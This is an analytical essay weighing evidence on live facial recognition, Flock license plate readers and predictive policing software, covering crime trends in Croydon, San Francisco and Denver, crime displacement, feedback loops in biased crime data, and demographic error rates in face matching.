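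These arrests also differ from the ones that plate readers are supposed to produce. Live facial recognition mostly finds people whom police or the courts already want, so it seldom identifies the culprit in an unsolved crime. In Becker's model, it raises the chance of punishment for suspects police have already named, but does little to raise it for the much larger number of offenders who remain unidentified.

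Finding wanted people can still matter a great deal to victims. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Garbett notes that the most common offenses were forms of theft, followed by breaches of court orders and similar conditions. Some of those arrested would have committed more crimes if they had remained free, but the number of crimes prevented depends on how often they were offending and how long the courts held them, which can't be determined from the arrest total.

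### Crime in Croydon

A pilot in Croydon, south London, comes closest to testing the effect of live facial recognition on crime. From October 2025 to March 2026, police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street and switched them on only when officers were present. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, with one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offenses against women and girls fell by 21%.

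The force presents the fall in crime as evidence that the cameras work, but it gives no figures for a comparison area. It also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hot spot, so crime there might have fallen anyway.

The 10.5% figure comes from comparing a period with fixed cameras to the previous year, when police were already using mobile facial recognition cameras. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports 249 arrests from the technology in the borough between the start of 2024 and January 2026. The pilot produced 103 of them in its first three months, and most of the others probably came from vans that were already visiting before it began.

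The fixed cameras averaged one arrest every 35 minutes of use, so they ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or roughly four hours a week. They could still have had a wider effect, because the arrests may have removed some active offenders. People passing a camera on a lamppost also may not know whether it is on, so it could deter them, as the cameras in Medellín apparently did. But Croydon's visible teams of officers could have deterred crime without facial recognition, and the published figures cannot separate the two effects.

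In January 2026, the Metropolitan Police promised to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness. By June, it planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, was citing the drop in Croydon's crime as one of the pilot's results (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). The expansion would allow a proper comparison if police chose at random which streets get cameras first and kept the number of officers the same.

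### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest evidence that facial recognition changes a whole population's behavior concerns protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on local unrest. They found that unrest led local authorities to buy more facial recognition technology and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

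The second finding is harder to establish, because unrest often dies down by itself after a peak, which is also when the authorities buy equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest in places that had invested more in the technology. According to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, they also checked whether differences in local wealth could explain the pattern and reached the same conclusion. However, data on unrest may be incomplete in a country that censors the news, and the gaps may be larger where the authorities are most determined to suppress protest.

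The result supports the basic idea of deterrence, but it does not show that facial recognition reduces burglary or robbery, which Beraja and colleagues did not set out to measure. Unlike a protester, who has to appear in public, often where the police expect a crowd, a burglar can cover his face and choose an empty street. The separate study of street cameras in China does concern crime, but it measured the number of cameras rather than what facial recognition added.

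Deterring peaceful protest would harm civil liberties. Rowley told the London Assembly in November 2025 that he would be "nervous about the chilling effects" of using live facial recognition at protests. He said his force had not yet done so, but he would not rule it out for a particularly violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend.

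## City crime figures and whether crime moves elsewhere

Much of the public case for the cameras rests on figures like Croydon's, which show crime falling after police install the technology. a16z cites similar figures from San Francisco, Denver and Las Vegas. Crime fell sharply in San Francisco and Denver, but it was also falling almost everywhere else.

### The national decline

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell by 9.3% and property crime by 12.4% from 2024 to 2025. Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports that the murder rate fell by 18.5%, matching the lowest rate since the FBI's national estimates began. It also reports that violent crime fell in communities of every size, including rural counties.

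In *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, Lopez and Boxerman (2026) tracked crime in 40 large cities for the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank. Homicides fell by 21% across the 35 cities with data, and fell in 31 of them. Carjackings fell by 43%, though only nine cities supplied data. In their July 2026 update, Lopez and Boxerman found that homicides fell a further 18% in the first half of 2026. They warn that their figures are not evidence for or against any policy.

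A decline this broad must have included many places without Flock cameras, since the company estimates that its customers' areas account for a little over 40% of the country's crime. Some of those places have license plate readers from its competitors. The council's president, Adam Gelb, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the main causes appear to be national, because crime fell in cities with very different policies. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Crime in the U.S. fell in 2025. Will the trend continue?* (2025) thought that part of the fall in murder was the end of the pandemic surge.

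Better years tend to follow unusually bad ones, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean, and this alone can produce a large fall in crime. Suppose 100 cities each average 60 homicides a year, and only chance moves the yearly count up and down. In any one year, the ten cities with the most homicides would record about 74 each. The next year, those ten would average 60 again, a fall of almost a fifth. If they had bought cameras in between, most of them could have reported fewer homicides even if the cameras had no effect.

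Regression to the mean can also happen within a city. Battistin, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing*, found that the neighborhoods hit hardest by the city's 2023 crime wave had the largest declines by 2025, although police had withdrawn officers from many of them. Cameras installed there in 2023 would have seemed very effective even if they had no effect. Regression probably doesn't explain the whole decline, and Battistin and colleagues attribute part of it to more proactive policing.

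The choice of starting year matters just as much. In the cities Lopez and Boxerman studied, car theft in the first half of 2026 was 51% lower than in the first half of 2023, but only 3% lower than in the first half of 2019.

This weakens Hanania's argument that Flock cameras probably explain the national decline. Plate readers should affect car theft more than most crimes, yet robbery fell by 41% and residential burglary by 50% between the first halves of 2019 and 2026. Car theft also rose from 2020 to 2023, while Flock was signing up police agencies. The cameras may still have helped, since the spike in car theft, which KIRO 7 (2026) links to a security flaw in some Kias and Hyundais, might have been worse without them.

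### San Francisco

San Francisco deployed 400 plate readers and 80 drones in 2024. According to a16z, major crimes fell by 44% from 2023 to 2025, and car thefts by 54%. Police figures for 2025 are consistent with this. KTVU's *San Francisco crime fell 25% in 2025* (2026) reports 28 homicides, the fewest since 1954. If "major crimes" means the same thing in both sources, crime fell by about a quarter in both 2024 and 2025. But 2025 was the third straight year of decline (SFist, 2025), so crime had started falling before the city deployed the readers.

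The table compares the changes from 2024 to 2025 with those elsewhere.

| Offense | San Francisco | Lopez and Boxerman's cities | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | -20% | -21% | -18.5% |
| Robbery | -24% | -23% | -18.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | -44% | -27% | -22.7% |
| All property crime | -27% | Not given | -12.4% |

Homicide and robbery in San Francisco fell by about as much as in other large cities. Car theft is the advocates' best evidence. The city had about 5,400 car thefts in 2024 and just over 3,000 in 2025. If thefts had fallen at the same rate as in the other cities, there would have been about 3,900 in 2025, so something local may have prevented roughly 900. The timing also fits, because about two thirds of the two-year decline came in 2025, after the city had deployed the license plate readers.

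The cameras probably don't explain the whole gap of 900 thefts, because the city also took other measures against crime. City leaders also credited a surge in convictions and efforts to hire more officers, according to Axios' *Violent crime drops in SF as major U.S. cities see broad declines* (2026). A center set up to coordinate action against drug markets made 6,683 arrests in 2025, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco has Lowest Homicide Rate in 70 Years* (2026). In the same release, the department praises the Real-Time Investigation Center, which brings together the readers, drones and cameras, but that center became fully operational only in December and can't explain much of the year's decline. If the readers reduced car theft by the 5% to 11% that Mourtgos and Adams estimated across 216 agencies, they would account for between a fifth and a half of the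 gap.

### Denver before and after the switch-off

Denver's homicides fell from 96 in 2021 to 37 in 2025. The Denver Gazette gives the figures for the years in between as 89, 84 and 70. The 2021 figure was the highest since 1990, so starting from that year makes the decline look larger. Denver began using Flock cameras in about 2024, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), so the decline began before the cameras were in use.

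More than half of the decline came in 2025. Lopez and Boxerman recorded a smaller fall that year than the police did, 41% against 48%, probably because they collected their data earlier. It was still the largest fall in their sample, but Washington and Omaha both recorded 40%. Denver's police chief, Ron Thomas, credited faster police response, medical treatment at the scene and long-term prevention, according to CBS News' *Denver homicides fell 48% in 2025, among city's lowest totals since 1990* (2026). Elsewhere in the city's announcements, police also mentioned technology, and a16z itself lists extra officers and better lighting on the most violent blocks.

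The city switched off its 110 plate readers on March 31, 2026. Three weeks later, Thomas said there had been about six homicides in ten days and that the total for the year was 50% higher than at the same point in 2025. The readers had been on for 90 of the 111 days in that comparison. a16z quotes Thomas's statement as a sign of what happens when a city removes its cameras, though Thomas did not directly blame the switch-off. He did say it had hampered investigations.

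The city had recorded 26 homicides by July 1, up 37%, according to Axios' *Denver crime keeps falling — except for homicides* (2026). That implies 19 in the same period of 2025. Counts this small can easily differ by seven through chance. Detectives had solved 23 of the 26 cases, so losing the readers had not stopped them from solving most homicides.

Car theft is a better test of the readers. It was 27% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The readers were on for the first three months of 2026, but April, the first month without them, had 312 thefts, compared with 439 in April 2025, according to a local television report reposted by Auto Buzz Today.

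Several other things were reducing car theft, so this does not show that the readers were useless. The statewide car theft rate fell 36.8% in 2025, according to the Colorado Division of Criminal Justice's *Colorado Crime Trends* (2026). Law enforcement experts cited by The Gazette (2026) credited a state law that made all car theft a felony. Denver had also begun letting owners share their stolen cars' GPS locations with police. Reported car thefts at the city's airport fell from 734 in 2023 to 76 by early November 2025, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025).

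Car theft fell faster in neighboring Aurora, which has plate readers, than in Denver. It was down 43.5% by April 12, 2026, according to the City of Aurora (2026). This might mean Denver would have done better with its readers on, but Aurora had also begun allowing officers to chase suspected stolen cars, and its figure mostly covers months when Denver's readers were still working.

Garry's List's *Flock Cameras Keep Proving They Work*, which argues for the cameras, says car thefts in Richmond, California, rose by 33% after the city turned its cameras off. Car theft rose in one city and fell in another, so each side can cite an example that supports its view. A useful study would include every city that turned off its cameras and compare each with similar cities that kept them on.

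### Las Vegas and record years

The main evidence from Las Vegas is the share of murders solved. a16z says the city's partnership with Flock added less than 1% to the police budget, and that police now solve well over 90% of murders, the highest rate in the country. It gives no rate from before the partnership, so the cameras' effect is unclear. Denver's detectives solved 88% of homicides in the first half of 2026, with the city's license plate readers off for half that time.

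Ulevitch and Immerman add that crime in Las Vegas has often fallen by 20% or more in a year, but they don't say which crimes or years they mean. In 2025, a 20% decline in homicide, robbery or car theft would have been close to average for a large city.

They also cite Tulsa, where police solved every homicide from 2024, and Lakewood, Washington, which in 2025 had its first year without a homicide in at least two decades. Flock has thousands of customers, and some of them will have a record year whether or not the cameras reduce crime. Among 100 towns that average three homicides a year, about five would have none in any given year by chance.

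### What counts as a crime solved with Flock

Flock Safety's most quoted statistic is that it helps solve 700,000 crimes a year, or about 10% of reported crime in the United States. The figure comes from a survey of its customers from April to June 2023. According to Hanania, Flock asked customers how many arrests police could attribute directly to a Flock camera and requested the case records. Flock extrapolated from 123 usable responses to all its customers.

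The customers were not a random sample of police agencies. Arrest counts also differ from counts of solved crimes, because one robbery can lead to three arrests and one arrest can clear a dozen burglaries. Police had to judge whether to credit the camera, which is difficult when a case also involved a witness, a fingerprint and a phone record.

Flock employees did the study, with two academics overseeing it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told 404 Media that he would have done things "much differently" (*Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). He had since concluded that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime* (2024) quotes more of the investigation, in which Nhan said that he and his colleague had joined late in the process. For a later study, Flock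 suggested which police departments to contact, and Nhan told one department that he hoped for data with a "big swing" after it adopted the cameras. Forbes also put the 10% claim to six criminal justice academics, and 404 Media describes the academic response in Forbes as widespread criticism.

The 2023 study also reported that one extra camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. A department of 100 officers would need 100 more cameras, which would cost around $300,000 a year. This is only a correlation, and Mourtgos and Adams write in City Journal that Flock's comparisons reflect which cities have crime problems as much as they reflect the cameras.

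The claim of "one in five" comes from a newer survey, Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). Nearly 700 agencies responded, and 307 of them estimated the share of their solved crimes in which Flock had helped. Flock used FBI data on each agency's crimes and clearances to give larger departments more weight, and arrived at 20% of cleared cases. The FBI data improved the weighting but could not be used to check the agencies' estimates. The respondents resembled Flock's other customers in population size, but agencies that liked the product may have been more willing to answer.

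a16z turned this into 20% of all *reported* crime in the areas where Flock operates, which is a much larger claim. Flock gives a national clearance rate of 9.2% for car theft. Out of 1,000 reported thefts, police would clear 92, and a fifth of those is about 18. A fifth of all reported thefts would be 200.

Flock's two estimates are also hard to reconcile. The new estimate, a fifth of its customers' cleared cases, equals about 8% of cleared cases nationwide if those customers account for about 40% of crime and clear cases at a typical rate. The older study credited Flock with helping solve 10% of all reported crime, most of which police never clear. The new estimate would be lower than the old one even if police had cleared every reported crime, although Flock's network had grown in the meantime.

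Flock's figure of one million investigations is broader still. It includes help for neighboring departments, some drone deployments, and cases where the cameras only provided a lead. Flock calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate and says it is consistent with the fall in crime reported by the FBI, but Flock used that fall as one of the inputs to the estimate.

None of these surveys measures how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. Garry's List credits the cameras with helping to clear 35 homicides in Atlanta in one year. But Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no meaningful rise in the city's clearance rates after an eightfold increase in the number of linked cameras. Both can be true if detectives used the cameras in cases they would otherwise have solved more slowly or by other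 means.

### How crime moves

Even a real local decline in crime may overstate the benefit because of displacement. A burglar who notices cameras on one street may go to another street, wait until the patrol leaves, arrive on foot instead of by car, or switch to shoplifting. Displacement can still reduce harm, as when a man who used to rob people at gunpoint starts stealing from shops instead.

Most studies of hot spot policing suggest that crime moving to nearby streets is a smaller problem than one might expect. *Hot spots policing and crime reduction* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, and crime fell noticeably in 62 of them. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, they more often found that it had fallen too than that it had risen. Offenders may not know exactly where the extra patrols stop, and many crimes depend on a particular place,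 such as a bar or a badly lit parking lot, that has no equivalent nearby.

Researchers usually check for displacement by counting crimes within a block or two of the hot spot. This can miss a thief who drives across town, or crime that spreads thinly over many streets. Suppose extra patrols prevent ten crimes on one street, while 50 nearby streets each gain a tenth of a crime on average. Nobody would notice the change on any one of those streets, but together they would have five more crimes, which would cancel half the benefit.

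An experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, was large enough to look for such small changes. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomize extra policing and municipal services across 1,919 high-crime streets, as described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021). For eight months in 2016, some streets received about twice the usual patrol time, some received services such as better lighting and cleaning, some received both, and the rest received neither.

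Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, though the estimates were imprecise, and property crime appeared to move to streets nearby. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a citywide reduction in total crime of more than about 2% to 3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5%. Violence may move less than property crime because a thief can look for another target, while a man who gets into a fight outside a bar has no planned crime to commit elsewhere.

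The Braga review and the Bogotá study may conflict less than they seem to. Most of the studies in the review were much smaller than Bogotá's and could not have detected small amounts of crime moving across a wide area. But Bogotá is one city, and its result for property crime may not hold in places where thieves have fewer alternatives.

Neither result transfers directly to plate readers. Plate readers should most affect property crimes by people with cars, who can easily move elsewhere. But a patrol protects only the street it is on, while any camera in the network can flag a car on a hot list. A thief who drives to the next town gains little if that town also has cameras and shares its alerts.

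### From San Francisco to Oakland

According to a16z, San Francisco's cameras pushed criminals into Oakland until Oakland also adopted Flock and the two police departments shared their data. This is a surprising claim from an investor in Flock, because it implies that part of San Francisco's reduction in crime came from moving crime to Oakland.

a16z offers no dates or crime counts to support it. A rise in Oakland after San Francisco installed its readers would not be enough, because Oakland had problems of its own. The rise would have to be concentrated in the offenses that fell across the bay, and police would have to be arresting more people in Oakland who had previously offended in San Francisco. Crime later fell in both cities. Briefly's *These Bay Area cities recorded a noticeable dip in crime in 2025* describes a similar pattern of decline in Oakland, in line with the national trend,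 so any displacement did not keep its crime rising.

Displacement would also distort any study that used Oakland as the comparison city. Suppose cameras in one city prevent 500 car thefts and push another 500 into the city next door. The first city records 1,000 fewer thefts and its neighbor 500 more. A study that compared the two would report an effect of 1,500 thefts, but the region has only 500 fewer. Diffusion causes the opposite error. If the cameras lead to the arrest of thieves who worked in both cities, thefts will also fall in the neighboring city, and the comparison will make the cameras look less effective than they are.

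Each city council also has reasons to ignore displacement. The first city pays for the cameras and counts all 1,000 fewer thefts as a benefit, even though 500 of them move to its neighbor. The neighbor then has a reason to buy cameras too, if only to push the thieves out again. Both councils may find their purchases worthwhile even if the region gets little for the money.

Shared alerts could prevent this only if officers can respond to them. Garry's List, which supports the cameras, says Oakland's system produced more than 210,000 alerts for stolen cars and plates in six months, or over 1,100 a day, from nearly 189 million plate reads. Many were probably repeat sightings of the same cars, but a thief who passes ten cameras without seeing a police car may conclude that the cameras don't matter.

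Thieves can also stay where they are and change their methods. Removing the plate works less well against Flock's software than against older readers, but a more careful thief can copy the plate of another car of the same model and color. The plate would then match the vehicle, which may lead police to the other car's innocent owner. People who steal cars for a living are the most likely to do this, so the cameras may catch mostly teenagers and other careless offenders.

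Researchers could test for these shifts mostly with data that cities already have. They would need the date each camera started working and monthly counts of each offense across the whole metropolitan area, including towns without cameras. A rise in reports of stolen or copied plates would suggest that offenders had changed methods, and arrest records would show whether they were traveling farther from home. Most importantly, researchers would need to compare the region's total with totals in similar regions that installed cameras later. If thefts in San Francisco fell while the Bay Area's total followed the trend elsewhere, extra thefts in neighboring towns would have offset the city's decline.

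## Bias in crime data: models, simulations and audits

Crime forecasts and most studies of patrols and cameras rely on police records, which miss more crime in some neighborhoods than in others. Software that doesn't correct for this can send officers back to places they already watch closely and away from places where victims have stopped calling the police.

### How crimes get into police records

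A crime enters police data when someone reports it and the police record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80% of reported crimes to victims or witnesses and only about 6% to officers at the scene. It also cites research in Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and police tended to accept their complaints. Police more often rejected reports from the White working class, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

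Trust in the police affects reporting too. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites a study in which residents' willingness to report depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they thought them effective. Another study found that people in poorer neighborhoods were less inclined to report crime, though a later analysis of national survey data found this only among men.

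Drug possession has no victim to report it, so police learn about most of it by stopping and searching people. If they search more people on one street, they will record more drug crime there even if drug use is the same everywhere.

The records the software learns from therefore matter a great deal. PredPol's trial in Los Angeles used property crimes that police mostly hear about from victims. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field trial in Pittsburgh, left out arrests and drug offenses and used selected offense reports and 911 calls. Forecasts about people have more often used arrests, as Chicago's list did. The Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with that list's highest risk scores were Black men, some of whom had no violent record.

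Victim reports can also bias forecasts. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 of them in one district and 30 in the other. A forecast based on reports will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. Akpinar and colleagues simulated this problem for Bogotá, using survey estimates of how often people in each district suffered crimes and reported them. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), two forecasting methods in that simulation predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom called the police. Those districts would get too little protection, whereas arrest data usually leads to too much policing.

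An auditor can look for gaps in crime reporting without knowing the true amount of crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags the ones that stand out. A flag may mean that residents don't report crime or that the area really is different, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

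### Two districts and one patrol

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a standard probability model to show how a forecast can reinforce itself. The model is an urn of colored balls, in which each ball represents a recorded crime and its color represents the district. Each day, police patrol the district whose color matches a ball drawn at random. For every crime they find, they add another ball of that color.

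Suppose districts A and B each start with 100 records. A patrol finds six incidents on a day in A and five on a day in B. District A therefore has 6/11 of the crime, or 55%, and would get 55% of the patrols if they matched crime. But the police add no records for the district that they didn't visit. If A has a share x of the records, its average share of the new ones is

6x / (6x + 5(1 − x))

District A's share of new records is always larger than its share of existing records, unless one district already has all the records. With 50% of existing records, A gets 55% of the new ones, and with 60% it gets 64%. Each day's patrol therefore tends to raise A's share a little.

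The table follows this process with luck left out, by giving each district exactly its expected share of patrols.

| Time | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of patrols | A's share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 days | 420 | 330 | 56% | 54% |
| 1 year | 1,360 | 880 | 61% | 54% |
| 10 years | 14,500 | 6,300 | 70% | 55% |
| 100 years | 162,000 | 47,000 | 77% | 55% |

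After ten years, A has 20% more crime than B but more than twice as many patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share of patrols eventually reaches 100%, however small the difference in crime, but this can take a very long time. In this example, A's share would still be below 80% after a century.

In the first few months, luck matters about as much as the difference in crime. If patrols found five incidents a day in both districts, an even split of patrols would be fair, but whichever district happened to get more of the early visits would tend to keep getting more. In about three of every ten such cities, the patrols would settle into a split of 58 to 42 or more uneven. Chapman and colleagues found something similar when they ran PredPol's method on invented crimes scattered at random. According to Semsar and colleagues, hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none appeared when Chapman's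 team removed the feedback.

Police can correct for this bias by giving less weight to crimes they discover in places they visit often. Suppose they patrol district A on 60% of days and district B on 40%. They divide the number of incidents they find each day by those shares, so the six incidents in A count as 10 and the five in B count as 12.5. Over ten days, A adds 6 × 10 = 60 and B adds 4 × 12.5 = 50, which matches the true ratio of six to five. Ensign and colleagues used a variant that randomly discards records, with more discarded from the district that police visit more. With either method, a department can correct the data before they go into the software, without changing the software.

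Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call from both districts wherever the patrol is. If reports reflect true crime and make up half of the data, A's share of patrols in this example settles at about 57%, close to the correct 55%. As Ensign and colleagues emphasize, reports don't remove the error completely, but the example shows that a forecast based mostly on residents' reports is far less likely to create a runaway loop than one based on what officers find.

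They also tested PredPol's published method on data from Oakland, California. Its forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the correct split between two neighborhoods. After the correction, the forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

The correction requires a department to know where its patrols went and which records came from them, and it assumes that officers look equally hard everywhere. If they search every young man they meet in A and almost nobody in B, dividing by the number of visits will leave that bias in the data. The model also omits deterrence. If patrols in A prevented crime, they would reduce reports from A, which could slow or reverse the feedback loop.

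### Drug policing in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated such a loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without police data, they built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not White, than in the rest of the city.

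Lum and Isaac then fed the police's drug records into PredPol's published algorithm and noted which squares it flagged each day in 2011. Policing those squares would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. The survey suggested that all these groups used drugs at about the same rate.

The first simulation assumed that extra patrols would not find extra crime. In a second, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the software sent police. The forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

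Critics questioned whether drug users' homes are a good guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG, the human rights research group that published Lum's summary of the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the records concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It correctly adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey. However, the result does depend on the extra 20%, which Lum and Isaac chose for illustration rather than measured. The simulation is a strong argument against training software on drug arrests, but a weaker one against the burglary and car crime forecasts that PredPol tested in Los Angeles.

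### A comparison with hot spot maps in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to test whether an ordinary hot spot map would have been any fairer, which Lum and Isaac had not done. They distributed 40 or 400 simulated officers among the city's neighborhoods each day for 300 days. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighborhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The crimes they detected went into the data for the next day's forecast. In half the scenarios, residents also reported 40% of all crimes.

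The researchers compared PredPol's method with two heat maps. One used only the past month's crimes, as hot spot policing often does, and the other used at least a year's. They ran each method with all crimes and then with only aggravated assaults. The study had eight scenarios in total, and the researchers repeated each one 20 times.

On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in the number of police relative to crime. The long-history map usually had the widest racial gaps. But PredPol's results worsened over the 300 days more often than the heat maps' did, as the next table shows.

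| Scenarios, out of eight, in which the measure got worse | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even treatment of neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol also got worse faster on most measures, although the racial gap in the share of police changed fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, police were detecting the most crime under the long-history map in six of the eight scenarios. A city that used PredPol for several years might therefore lose PredPol's early advantage, but 300 days is too short to tell.

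The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. With all crimes, patrols mostly shifted toward White neighborhoods, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton received more police than their share of crime justified. With only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods. Black neighborhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations, so the shift toward White neighborhoods often narrowed the gap at first.

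These results are evidence against the idea that feedback always sends more police to Black neighborhoods. They are weaker evidence that PredPol is fair, because Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of its crimes and assumed that residents reported crime at the same rate everywhere. If the records overstate crime in Black neighborhoods, a method that follows them closely will look fairer than it is. The simulation, like the urn model, also left out any effect of patrols on crime.

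### Where the software sent police, and whom they arrested

The Markup (2021) analyzed 5.9 million actual PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties. Its reporters had downloaded the forecasts from an unsecured site. They compared the residents of the most-targeted neighborhoods with the population of the whole city or county. The neighborhoods were census block groups, which usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents.

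In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. White residents were overrepresented in only eight places, and low-income households in 27. In Salisbury, Maryland, at least 26% of residents in the median block group were Black, compared with at least 51% on average in the most-targeted ones. Across all block groups, the number of forecasts was fairly weakly correlated with the Black population, with a median correlation of 0.16. However, block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, and where The Markup could look at single blocks, the forecasts tended to fall on those with more Black and Latino residents.

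The Markup rarely knew whether officers had followed the forecasts. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days randomly assigned to the software with arrests on days assigned to analysts. PredPol's founders took part in the study, so they had an interest in the result. The table shows the proportion of arrests in each division that were of Black or Latino people, calculated from the published counts.

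| Division | Black, analyst days | Black, software days | Latino, analyst days | Latino, software days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 12% | 11% | 69% | 69% |
| North Hollywood | 15% | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| Southwest | 66% | 67% | 30% | 30% |

The proportions hardly changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance (P = 0.70). The total number of arrests did not change significantly either.

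Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on software days. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the software's boxes also contained more crime, and that arrests per crime were the same or lower. Adjusting for crime in this way is reasonable if victims reported most of those crimes, but less so if officers recorded more crimes because they were there. Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and arrests of White people from 20 to 32. Most of the arrests of Black people were in Southwest. The difference in racial mix could be due to chance (P = 0.40), but the numbers are too small to rule out a real change.

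Both studies can be right because they compare the software with different things. Suppose half of a city's people live in mostly Black neighborhoods, and the analyst and the software each put 16 of their 20 boxes there. The Markup's method would find a large disparity, because half of the population gets 80% of the boxes, but the Los Angeles method would find none, because the software and the analyst put the same number of boxes in those neighborhoods. Brantingham and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The Markup concluded that the software, at best, reproduced the way officers had already been policing.

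The trial could not detect a feedback loop either. It switched between the two maps from day to day, but crimes from all days went into the same records, so any distortion that built up would have affected both maps. It also counted only arrests, and Los Angeles police make about 60 contacts with the public for every arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops and searches rose without arrests rising too, but they had no data to check this.

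Neither study can show whether the targeted neighborhoods received too much policing or the protection they needed. Some of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis its software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They found a way to even this out, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" with the most crime victims. That would be a good reason if the crime records were accurate, which is disputed.

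### Errors in matching faces

Facial recognition software can itself make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Researchers can measure this directly by running searches for people whose identities they know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search photographs of people they have detained. It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and White people.

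The table shows how often the software returned a wrong face when the person was not in the database, at a matching threshold of 0.8.

| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |

The White rate may reflect only one or two mistakes, so the exact ratio between the groups means little, but the laboratory found the gap statistically significant. The result for Black women comes from 60 volunteers with several photographs each, and a few volunteers may account for many of the errors. The laboratory grouped people by self-reported ethnicity, not measured skin color. The person at risk from these errors is usually someone in the police database who becomes a suspect because they look like the person in the search photograph.

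At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it found the right person in only 92% of searches, compared with almost 100% with no threshold. It also missed Black people more often than White or Asian people. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer possible suspects.

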